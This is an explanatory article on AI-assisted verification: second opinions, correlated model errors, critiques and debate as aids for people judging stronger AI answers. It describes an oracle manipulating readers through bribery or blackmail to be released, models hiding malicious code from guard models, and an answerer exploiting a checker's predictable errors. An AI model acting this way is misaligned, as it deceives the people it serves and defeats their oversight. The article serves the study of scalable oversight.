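# AI-assisted verification and the capability gap between answerer and questioner

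## The answerer, the questioner and the gap between them

AI-assisted verification is the use of AI to help a person judge an AI system's answer. The *answerer* is the system that gave the answer, and the *questioner* is the person who asked and must decide whether to accept it. The questioner needs help when the answerer knows more or argues better than they do. If this gap is large, a true answer and a persuasive false one can look alike to the questioner. A *checking aid* is any tool or model that helps the questioner tell them apart.

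Suppose a shop owner's lease has a clause that makes the tenant pay for roof repairs. The roof leaks, the landlord sends the bill, and the owner asks a strong AI model whether the clause is enforceable. The model answers that it is not. It quotes the relevant section of a real statute correctly, explains how courts have applied it and rebuts the landlord's likely reply. But the statute protects people who rent homes and doesn't apply to shops, and the clause is binding. The owner, who has never read a statute, sees nothing wrong with the answer and refuses to pay. The answer would look the same to the owner whether the error was accidental or deliberate.

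### How answers alone can do harm

Much of the early thinking about this problem grew out of a proposal to make AI safer by limiting it to answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined this kind of system, called an Oracle AI. A system that cannot move money or run machinery can do little harm directly, but the paper found that even this narrow design poses considerable control problems.

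*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) shows that even a perfectly sealed oracle can affect the world through its answers, because people act on them. In the paper's model, the oracle picks one output from a list. Most outputs end the episode, but at least one would eventually lead its readers to release the oracle, which carries the highest reward. An oracle that maximises reward therefore picks that output. The output might work by feigned benevolence, bribery or blackmail, or by shifting events in ways its readers do not notice. The argument deliberately makes pessimistic assumptions: the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it gains from escaping, and a suitable message exists. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that nobody knows how easily answers can manipulate people.

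An oracle can also influence events even if it has no goal of doing so. In a small simulation in the same paper, an oracle forecasts the profits of fictional companies, and its published forecasts sway investors and customers. Each company then earns 70% of what it would have earned without the forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earns 7.8 if the oracle predicts 6.

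Both remedies in the paper restrict the answerer. A *counterfactual oracle* earns reward only in rare episodes when nobody reads its answer and an automatic system scores it against what happened, so swaying readers earns it no reward. A *low-bandwidth oracle* may choose only from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. Neither would serve the shop owner well. A counterfactual oracle needs questions whose outcome a machine can later measure, and most lease clauses never come before a court. A low-bandwidth oracle would return only a yes or no, with no reasons to examine. Checking aids instead strengthen the questioner and leave the answerer free to explain its answers.

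The 2012 paper assumes an oracle of at least human-level intelligence and treats weaker systems as little threat. That limit is sensible for studying oracles that might persuade people to release them, but it is too narrow for the lease example. A model can fall short of people in many respects and still know far more property law than this tenant. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed a research programme in which particular people practise overseeing models that surpass them in specific ways. Armstrong and O'Rourke include even weaker systems, counting news aggregators that feed readers their own opinions as very weak manipulative oracles.

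### Two readings of the danger

How much a checking aid can achieve depends on what makes a strong answerer dangerous. On the *relative reading*, the risk depends on how much more capable the answerer is than the particular questioner. A property lawyer would see at once that the statute concerns homes, so the answer that leads the shop owner to lose a lawsuit would not harm the lawyer. A good checking aid therefore lowers the risk, because it in effect makes the owner a more capable questioner.

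On the *absolute reading*, the risk begins once the answerer passes some fixed level of skill at exploiting human minds, whoever the listener is. Checking aids then help less, because a human still makes the decision. If an aid warns the owner about the statute, a skilled enough answerer can talk the owner out of heeding the warning.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold of roughly this absolute kind. It lists the capability levels at which the company expects a model to pose severe risks, and one is the ability to "systematically and substantially" change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The definition does not refer to the listener's capability. However, Google marks the level as exploratory, and its concern is people who misuse a model on a large scale rather than a model that misleads its own user. It also argues against the costliest security measures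 partly because social defences are viable, which is a relative consideration. Such a threshold concerns what a model could do, which Google DeepMind (2026) measures separately from how often a model tries to manipulate people.

The relative reading has a more exact form. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had language models play games in which one player, the Houdini, tries to slip something past another, the Guard. Each model received two ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess: one for its play as Houdini and one for its play as Guard. If H is the Houdini's rating and G the Guard's, the Guard wins with probability

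p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

The Guard has an even chance of winning when the ratings are equal. A Guard rated 200 points below its opponent wins about 24% of the time, and one rated 400 points below wins about 9% of the time.

The two separate ratings matter because general intelligence is a poor predictor of who will fool whom. In one of the games, the Houdini had to hide malicious behaviour in a computer program. Even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half their games against the weakest Guards, because it is hard to write a program that hides a trap and still passes its ordinary tests. The *capability gap* is therefore how far the answerer's skill at misleading exceeds the questioner's skill at detecting it, with whatever help the questioner has, rather than the difference in their general intelligence. An answerer that misleads by accident counts too, because its fluency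 makes the error just as hard to detect.

The formula depends only on the difference between H and G, so adding 300 points to both changes nothing, which fits the relative reading. The absolute reading also requires a limit on what ability can achieve, and the same paper includes one. Engels and colleagues model each rating as a line that rises with general ability between two plateaus. On the lower plateau, a player cannot play at all. On the upper one, extra ability adds nothing, as in tic-tac-toe, where two perfect players always draw. If a person's ability to detect false answers has a ceiling that no aid can lift, while answerers keep getting better at misleading, then more help makes no difference past that ceiling and the absolute reading is correct. If the ability to mislead also has a ceiling, the danger may level off. Models played both roles in these games, so the results do not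 show where the ceiling is for people.

There are reasons to think that an AI's ability to mislead people has limits. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, argues that creatures that any untrusted party could easily manipulate would have fared badly in evolution, so easy ways to manipulate a human should not exist. Barnes adds that long acquaintance with AI companions and assistants may open new ways. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* allows for more manipulation, arguing that a powerful system could bring most people to do something slightly crazy, such as turning on a trusted adviser, but could not convince them that 1 + 1 = 3. The owner could still be misled about the lease, because they can check a sum unaided but not a point of property law.

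Experiments on persuasion give each reading some support. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran nearly 19,000 text conversations in which an AI or a human tried to change someone's mind or, in one study, to raise money for charity. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, who chose the issues, did paid research on them and competed for cash prizes. The debaters shifted participants' agreement with a policy by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and AI shifted it by about 13. If the fixed level in the absolute reading is the skill of the best human persuaders, AI has passed it, at least in text.

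Even so, AI shifted opinions only modestly, and most of the effect faded. When the researchers went back to listeners five to ten months later, an initial effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. AI's advantage also seems to come from the number of claims it makes rather than from a special insight into the human mind. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, but only about 12 when the researchers held it to messages of human length at human speed. Under those limits, its lead over debaters who had trained against it vanished. A checking aid could plausibly help listeners who are overwhelmed by claims.

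Listeners' own knowledge made some difference, as the relative reading predicts. AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew little about the issue beforehand and 5.4 among those who knew more. The reduction is modest, and it concerns the lead over humans rather than the whole effect. Far more worrying for the shop owner is that listeners could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with the listener's sense that the other party had lied or made things up. The conversations were about policy, where people may reasonably differ, and the listeners had no checking aid. Still, the owner would have needed to sense falsehood in a fluent text, and these listeners did not show that ability.

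### Why checking can be easier than answering

Helping the questioner can work only because judging an answer often takes much less skill than producing it. Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku. Solving one means trying many candidates against the rules, while checking a finished grid means looking for repeated digits in each row, column and box. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives a more extreme example. Recovering two primes of a thousand digits each from their product is practically impossible, but anyone given the primes can multiply them and compare the result in a fraction of a second. In both cases, the checker can confirm the answer without repeating the search that led to it.

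Such puzzles are famous because their solutions are easy to check, so they are a poor basis for generalising. Wei lists tasks whose results are not easy to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. In an extreme case from computer science, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it stops.

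A questioner who receives a program too tangled to follow can send it back and ask for a plainer one. This helps with answers that look difficult, but not with wrong answers that look plain, as the lease answer did.

A long plan is hard to verify because one hidden flaw can make it fail. Suppose the owner asks for a plan to refit and reopen the shop, and the model returns 300 steps. Each is sensible by itself, but a permit obtained at step 40 expires before step 210, which depends on it. To be sure the plan works, the owner must check every step and how the steps interact, and 300 steps make 44,850 pairs. Approving the plan means claiming that nothing anywhere in it is wrong, and that claim has no short proof that the owner could simply look over.

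The claim that a plan has a flaw is much easier to test than the claim that it has none. Once someone says "look at the permit in step 40 and the date of step 210", the owner can check this in a minute. Jan Leike makes the same observation about software in the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in a large body of code, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can judge whether it is one much more easily than they could have found it. If the second model finds nothing, it remains uncertain whether the plan is flawless or has a flaw too well hidden for that model to find.

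### The checking aids, and two questions about them

The simplest aid is a *second opinion*, another model's own answer to the same question. The owner can also compare answers from several oracles. In a *critique*, a model explains what is wrong with a given answer, for instance that the statute covers only homes. In a *debate*, two models argue for opposing verdicts, and a judge, here the shop owner, decides between them. Other tools look up the sources an answer cites and check whether they support it. The questioner can also estimate how reliable the answerer is by asking random test questions with known answers. For mathematics and some software, the questioner can use a *proof checker*, a small fixed program that checks each step of a formal proof.

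Such aids keep the capability gap constant only if the owner's ability to detect errors with the aid grows as fast as the answerer's ability to mislead. If it grows more slowly, an aid that catches the lease error today will not catch it against next year's answerer, and the owner will accept more false answers each year even as the tools improve.

An aid may reduce the trust that the owner must place in AI systems, or it may only move that trust from one system to another. *Residual trust* is whatever the questioner must still take on faith after using an aid. An owner who accepts the lease answer because a second model approved it now relies on the second model instead of the first. Much of the case against using one AI to check another comes from this transfer of trust.

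Whether an aid keeps the gap from growing is separate from how much trust it requires. Suppose a critic model improves in step with the answerer, so that the owner wrongly accepts one answer in twenty every year. The gap stays constant, but the owner must trust the critic blindly, because the owner cannot follow its legal reasoning any better than the answerer's or tell whether it has begun to err or mislead. A proof checker requires little trust, because it is small enough for experts to inspect line by line and does not change when answerers improve, but it cannot help with the shop owner's question about the roof, which nobody can write as a formal proof.

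## Second opinions from another model

The shop owner's most obvious option is to ask a second model the lease question and see whether the answers match. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a careful version of this in their 2012 paper on Oracle AI, in which the questioner builds several oracles with different designs, keeps them from communicating and asks each the same question.

### Why separate oracles might converge on the truth

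The proposal relies on the game-theory idea of a *Schelling point*, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people who must meet in a strange city and cannot phone each other will probably both go to the best-known square, their Schelling point, because each expects the other to think of it. If the questioner will believe only an answer that all the oracles give, an oracle that aims to mislead must guess which falsehood the others will choose. There are usually many falsehoods, and oracles with different designs have no common reason to prefer one of them. The truth is the same for all of them, so it is the natural answer for them to agree on.

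The 2012 paper acknowledges that oracles could converge on the answer that would please their listeners instead of the true one. Any oracle that can model its listeners can work out what they hope to hear without communicating with the other oracles. The shop owner hopes to hear that the repair clause is unenforceable, which is false. The owner's question also suits this method poorly because a yes/no question has only one false answer, so oracles that aim to mislead will all give the same one.

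The paper therefore recommends using the comparison as an alarm for disagreement, not as a filter that accepts every answer on which the oracles agree. If one oracle answers yes and another no, at least one of them is wrong, whatever its design or aims, but agreement does not prove that an answer is correct.

### What an agreed answer is worth

The more often the two models make the same mistakes, the less their agreement should reassure the owner. Suppose each model answers 10% of yes/no questions wrongly. If the errors are independent, both models are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They therefore agree on 82% of questions, and 0.81/0.82, or 98.8%, of the agreed answers are right.

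Now suppose the second model errs in 60% of the cases where the first does. Both are then wrong on 6% of questions, each is wrong alone on 4%, and both are right on the remaining 86%. When the models agree, their answer is right with probability 0.86/0.92, or 93.5%. This is still better than the owner's 90% from one model, but most of the benefit is lost.

| How often the second model errs when the first does | Questions on which the models disagree | Share of the first model's errors that disagreement exposes | Agreed answers that are right |
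|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 18% | 90% | 98.8% |
| 60% | 8% | 40% | 93.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |

An owner who sees only the answers could easily prefer the wrong pair of models. The pair in the middle row looks more dependable because it disagrees less than half as often as the independent pair, but its agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is correct.

Two copies of one model would produce the bottom row, and so would a strong answerer that can predict the second model's mistakes. If the answerer tells the truth wherever the second model is right and gives the same false answer wherever it is wrong, the two agree on every question. Agreement should raise the owner's confidence only if it is more likely when the answer is true than when it is false. Here it is certain in both cases, so the owner learns nothing from it about whether an answer is true. If the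 second model is publicly available, the answerer may not need to predict much, since it could ask that model the question first. The second model may be giving its honest best answer throughout, without any deliberate collusion.

### How often models share their errors

*Correlated errors* are mistakes that two systems make on the same questions more often than chance would produce. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for them in hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset, with 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, two models that both erred chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

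This 60% is separate from the 60% in the table, which is how often the second model errs when the first does. The two rates multiply. With four options, if the second model errs in 60% of the first model's error cases and picks the same wrong option in 60% of those, an agreed answer is right 96.0% of the time, compared with 99.6% for independent models. Questions with more possible answers are therefore safer to cross-check than yes/no questions, but an agreed answer is still about ten times as likely to be wrong as it would be if the models were independent.

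Models from different companies can make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, though the researchers knew of no published link between the two. Across their datasets, models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture tended to share more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture.

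Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached the same conclusion with a more refined measure. Simple agreement is misleading, because two accurate models agree often merely by both being right. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this. It takes the observed share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, c_obs, and the share that independent models of the same accuracy would reach, c_exp, and computes

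κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

In the middle row of the table, c_obs is 0.92 and c_exp is 0.82, so κ is 0.10/0.18, or 0.56. A κ of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means complete overlap.

Goel and colleagues kept this formula and changed what goes into it. In their measure, called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement), c_obs is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Two models that are wrong in different ways therefore count as disagreeing. Two models that are both nearly undecided, one at 49% to 51% and the other at 51% to 49%, count as similar even though their top answers differ. The chance term becomes

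c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) × (average of 1/(n − 1)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the right option and n is the number of options in a question. The second part is the chance that two independent models land on the same wrong option. For yes/no questions with definite answers, CAPA gives the same result as the older measure.

The researchers used CAPA to test whether models are lenient towards others like themselves. Nine models acted as judges and marked other models' written answers to 8,707 hard questions as right or wrong, relying only on their own knowledge. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Because similar models may also be better ones, the researchers controlled for accuracy, and the correlation was still 0.35 to 0.65. One judge, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family,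 marked a small Qwen model right 71% of the time and a large Llama model, from Meta, 67% of the time, although the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the questions, by 51% to 41%.

Kim and colleagues explain how shared errors alone can produce such leniency. A judge that would get a question wrong marks the same wrong answer as correct when another model gives it. It also marks a better model's correct answer as wrong when its own answer would be different and mistaken. A second model weaker than the answerer would therefore give the shop owner false alarms as well as false reassurance.

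Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same band. More capable models made more similar mistakes, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. Faulty answer keys could still explain part of it. When the key is wrong, every model that gives the right answer appears to make the same mistake, and such cases form a growing share of the apparent errors as models improve.

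*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds strong correlation among current models too. When leading models judged which of two responses was better, the errors of models from different companies had a mean correlation of 0.42. This was about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models, so using a different company's model added almost no independence. If two such judges each erred 10% of the time, the second would be wrong in about 48% of the cases the first got wrong, and when they agreed, they would be right 94.7% of the time. Six of these judges provided about as much information as 1.9 independent ones. Adding five open-weight models, which were less accurate but erred on different cases, raised that to 3.8.

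In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of models on legal questions, the models that erred picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4%, but the vote did not always select it. Models could easily share an error about the shop owner's lease too. If most of their training text about tenants' rights concerns homes, several of them may apply the housing statute to a shop.

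Even when many models agree, they can all be wrong. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions, and all of them failed on 3.3%. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs of models predicted 0.11%. Pairwise figures like those above may therefore understate the risk of relying on a large panel.

Where there is no agreed answer key, models can also agree on an interpretation that people do not share. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified what had gone wrong for school students in 100 mathematics tutoring dialogues. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models agreed with one another at 0.76 to 0.78 but with the consensus of human raters at only 0.52 to 0.60. This resembles the concern in the 2012 paper about a rival meeting point, though here the models' agreement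 seems to have come from a shared way of reading the dialogues rather than a tendency to please the listener.

Agreement between models is still useful evidence, especially when users treat disagreement as a reason to look more closely. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compared programs that different models wrote for the same task, counting two programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs on a set of test inputs. The programs passed separate tests 95.2% of the time when the whole panel agreed, but only 52.9% of the time when it split.

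The same work suggests that the owner should ask a different model rather than repeat the question to the first. Errors correlated at 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models of different families. Extra samples from a single model stopped helping after about eight. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. On 77% of the science questions, the most consistent model gave the same answer in at least 80% of its attempts, and 48% of those repeated answers were wrong.

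### What people do with the extra answer

Even with a well-chosen second model, the owner learns only that the answers differ and must still decide which to believe. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, studied this decision in three experiments with an older and much weaker kind of AI. Participants judged whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. All saw an AI model's predictions, which were right for 15 of the 20 reviews, and some also saw a second opinion.

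In the first experiment, with 428 participants, the second opinions came from other people. They reduced *overreliance*, which means accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, but they also made participants reject the AI's correct predictions more often. Accuracy did not change significantly because the two effects roughly offset each other. When the second opinions mostly agreed with the AI, overreliance fell by about 12 percentage points and rejection of correct predictions rose by about 6. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, over 20 reviews a participant accepted about 0.6 fewer wrong predictions and rejected about 0.9 more correct ones.

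If those two effects stayed the same size, the second opinion would make no difference to accuracy when the AI was right about 66% of the time, and would lower it when the AI was right more often. Lu and colleagues also conclude that the better the first model, the more likely constant second opinions are to lower accuracy. That is a serious drawback for the shop owner, who consults a strong model because it is usually right. The exact threshold should not carry over to a capable second model, which would raise fewer false alarms than these second opinions, many of which were poor. Even the group that agreed with the AI most often did so on only 77% of reviews, and the group that agreed least often did so on 30%.

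Participants became less willing to follow the AI whenever the second opinion contradicted it, whether or not the AI was correct, so they did not seem to use the disagreement to work out who was right. Agreement did not make them trust the AI more. Lu and colleagues suspect that people treated the amount of disagreement as a rough gauge of the AI's quality and thought little further about the individual review.

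Whether second opinions were labelled as human or AI had no significant effect on how much people relied on the first AI. The researchers tested this in the second experiment, with 516 participants, by telling some people that the same human judgements came from another AI model. In two of the four groups given second opinions, accuracy was lower than among people given none. No second AI was involved, so the experiment doesn't show how people would handle the particular mistakes a real second model makes.

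The third experiment let 336 people decide when to ask for a second opinion, but only about a third of those offered one ever requested it. Among the 31 who requested second opinions that mostly agreed with the AI, overreliance was 47%, compared with 61% among similar people without that option, and wrongful rejection did not rise significantly. Their accuracy was 73%, compared with 69%, but the difference was not statistically significant in so small a group. These 31 people asked only slightly more often when they needed help, requesting a second opinion on 51% of the reviews the AI got wrong and 47% of those it got right.

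A more recent experiment, reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), used a far stronger model and harder questions. The researchers showed people the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, each with a short explanation. The questions covered specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour, and the researchers chose those on which the model was least confident. People got 28.4% right unaided and 38.3% with the two answers, about the same as the model alone (37.7%).

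Nearly all of the clear benefit came on questions where the model was already right, with human accuracy rising by 17.4 points, from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where the model was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, from 19.3% to 24.6%. That rise was not statistically significant, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest gain. Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. They also tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. Both suggestions came from the same model, so the second was not an independent opinion. A rival answer from another source might have prompted more doubt.

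The explanations helped most when they made an answer easy to check, for example by directing a reader to the relevant part of a long text. When checking was tedious, people accepted the suggestion instead of checking it. The lease answer is tedious to check for an owner who has never read a statute. A rival answer gives the owner another long argument to assess, whereas a critique can point to the one sentence that limits the statute to homes.

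Xu and colleagues also tried dividing the work between the model and people. The model split each question into about nine smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, passed the rest to people, and then assembled a final answer. Compared with a majority of unaided people, this raised accuracy by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts, 25 on questions about long texts, and 18 on very hard academic questions, though each of these groups had at most 20 questions. Accuracy fell by 42 points on graduate-level science questions, and from 35.2% to 29.5% over the whole set.

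The method got none of the 17 deception cases right. People had to say whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously, but the model split the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, into smaller questions, and none of them was about the assistant's conduct. If the shop owner's question were split in the same way, people might carefully check each sentence about the statute and never ask whether it covers shops.

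The owner's own judgement is also a second opinion, and it might differ more from a model's than another model's would. But the AI was wrong and the majority of unaided people were right on only 8.9% of the full set of questions, so a perfect method of choosing between them could have added about 9 points to the AI's 68.9% accuracy. The best method that Xu and colleagues tried, which compared the people's confidence with the model's, added 0.4 points, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance. On the deception cases, the model was no more confident when it was right than when it was wrong.

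People contributed something distinctive in those cases. In one set of transcripts, they noticed when an assistant was steering the conversation to get a researcher's email address, while the AI was better at spotting suspicious links. The participants were lay people recruited online, and a property lawyer checking a lease would contribute much more than they could.

### Asking chatbots to check posts

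The best evidence on how people use AI to check claims outside the laboratory comes from the social network X. Users there can tag xAI's chatbot Grok or the account of the AI search company Perplexity under a post and ask whether the post is true. *@Grok Is This True?* counted about 1.67 million such requests in English between February and September 2025. These users were mostly checking what other people had written, and the researchers were the ones who compared the two bots' answers.

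When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the claim true and the other false, so a user who consulted both would have had a clear warning on about one post in seven. Some of the disagreement reflects how hard the posts were to judge. On a sample of 100, Grok matched human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, but the fact-checkers matched one another only 64.0% of the time. *Fact-check?* (2026) reports a smaller difference in later figures. On 188 posts, Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time.

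Comparing chatbot answers during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025 would have exposed some errors and reinforced others. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts and found that Grok's verifications were often inaccurate and contradicted one another. Al-Monitor (2025) reported that Grok variously placed an airport from an AI-generated video in Beirut, Gaza and Tehran, so anyone who compared its replies could see that something was wrong. But Grok and Perplexity both confirmed a false rumour that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran, so a user who checked one against the other would have become more confident that it was true.

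People's choice of bot also follows their politics. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that people who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the reverse was true for Perplexity. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, the bots' fact-checks improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew that a verdict came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines, which did not happen with Perplexity. A second model can warn users only if they are willing to ask it and take its answer seriously.

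## Critiques that point to a possible error

A critique, unlike a second opinion, gives the shop owner something specific to check. Suppose a second model's critique of the lease answer is that the statute defines "tenant" as a person who rents a home. The owner can't assess the whole legal argument but can read the definition in the statute. This reduces the question of whether the answer is right to a question about one sentence, which a person with no legal training can often settle.

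Pointing to a possible error works only if the owner can test the objection. "Courts rarely apply this statute to commercial leases" is as hard for the owner to check as the original answer. An owner who accepts that claim is relying on testimony, as a jury does when it believes a witness.

### Early experiments with human reviewers

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained language models at OpenAI to write critiques of short summaries. People looked for faults in a summary either alone or with up to eight model-written critiques. With the critiques, they found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time.

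People can also accept false criticisms, so the researchers had some writers deliberately hide a fault in a summary and record what it was. Reviewers found the hidden fault 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without. The writers judged 71% of the criticisms valid when reviewers had critiques and 73% when they didn't, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the rest.

Saunders and colleagues also had the models classify whether a summary had a fault, yes or no, and compared these answers with the models' written critiques. The results suggest that models can detect faults that they do not explain in their critiques, and this gap did not clearly shrink in larger models. A critique that lists no serious fault is therefore weak evidence that the model detected none.

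OpenAI then applied the idea to computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), training a critic called CriticGPT. Paid programmers inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug, so the researchers had known bugs for training and testing. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than programmers from the same pool, who had a median of five years' experience with the language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. On errors that ChatGPT had made itself, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

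CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Its longer lists included more real bugs, but also more invented bugs and trivial complaints. When programmers edited CriticGPT's list, the result was about as thorough as the original and contained fewer invented bugs, though still more than people produced unaided.

In another test, CriticGPT examined answers that a human reviewer had rated flawless, most of them on subjects other than code. When it reported a problem, people who read its critique lowered the answer's rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second reviewers who saw no critique did so for only 6% of the answers rated flawless. The comparison is uneven because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Still, some of its critiques led people to serious faults that the first reviewer had missed.

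### One critique and a weaker judge

Researchers have since asked when a critique helps a judge, human or AI, that is weaker than the answerer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairings of a stronger model and a weaker one, with the weaker model as judge. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, where hidden tests determine whether a program is correct, and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids and produce the exact new grid.

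The stronger model wrote an answer, and the judge had to label it right or wrong. In the simplest condition, the judge saw only the problem and the answer. In *consultancy*, the stronger model also argued for its answer, unopposed. In the single-critique condition, a second copy of the stronger model examined the answer, declared it right or wrong and gave reasons. In *debate*, the two copies then exchanged further arguments. The critic could agree with the answer throughout.

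The researchers scored the judges by *macro-F1*, which stops a judge from scoring well by accepting everything. For right answers,

F1 = 2A / (2A + B + C),

where A is the number of right answers that the judge accepted, B the number of wrong answers it accepted and C the number of right answers it rejected. The F1 for wrong answers has the same form, with A now counting the wrong answers that the judge rejected, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. If 75 of 100 answers are right and a judge accepts all 100, its verdicts are correct 75% of the time. But its F1 is 0.86 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.43.

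Debate beat consultancy by 0.14 to 0.16 macro-F1 in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. Where debate helped, it was mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the larger of the two Qwen pairings, wrong answers that the judge accepted fell from 16.0% to 8.7% of all answers, while the share of right answers that it rejected hardly changed.

A single critique did as well as the full exchange. In the three pairings that benefited, judges reached the same verdict under both conditions on 94% to 99% of the problems. The amount of argument does not seem to explain the gain either. In the larger Qwen pairing, two consultants, each defending its own answer, did not significantly improve the judge's performance.

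### An objection tested and an objection dismissed

One of the programming problems asks for a tree, a set of points that branch out from a single root. Each point has a subtree size, which counts the point itself and everything below it, and these sizes must add up to a given total, s. The stronger model's program rejected a request as impossible only if s was smaller than the number of points, n. It should have rejected any s below 2n − 1, the smallest possible total. That total comes from a star, in which all the other points hang directly from the root, so the root has a subtree size of n and each of the other n − 1 points has a subtree size of 1.

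Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples in the problem statement and one trivial case, and accepted the program. The critic objected that the true minimum total is 2n − 1. The judge rederived this formula and tried a new input, n = 3 and s = 3. The smallest possible total for n = 3 is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so no such tree exists, but the program built one anyway. After these two checks, the judge reversed its verdict.

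In another case, a correct objection had no effect. The program starts with m = 1, doubles m while it is below n, and prints 4m. When n is 0, the doubling never starts and the program prints 4, but the right answer is 1. The critic pointed to this input but misreported the program's output as 0. The judge, a small OpenAI model, drew up a table of checks in which the program had a special rule for n = 0 and printed 1. The program has no such rule, but the judge dismissed the objection and accepted the program with 99% confidence. Tracing a few lines of code would have revealed both the bug and the critic's mistake.

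### What the critic and the judge must each do

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critique helps under two conditions: the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must test the critic's objection as a claim rather than summarise it as testimony.

Neither condition held in the two pairings that gained nothing. In the pairing of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the critic was slightly worse at classifying answers than the judge was alone, and in the smaller Qwen pairing it was better by only 0.7 points. The stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them in all five pairings, so this advantage alone is not enough to make a critique useful.

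In a further test on the larger Qwen pairing, the gain from debate depended largely on the judge's weakness. When the researchers replaced the judge with a model as strong as the critic, the gain fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. When they kept the weaker judge but simplified its instructions, the gain was 7.3. With both changes it was 1.9, too small to distinguish from zero. The judge's score in debate stayed at about 0.83 to 0.85 throughout, while its score in consultancy rose. A critique therefore helps most when the questioner, like the shop owner, can judge very little alone.

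To measure checking, the researchers had a Claude model read samples of the judges' correct verdicts. The model recorded whether the judge had done its own work, such as tracing the program, deriving the rule or building a counterexample.

| Stronger model and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checked: answer only | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: one critique | Judge checked: debate |
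|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 94% | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 78% | 88% | 100% | 91% |
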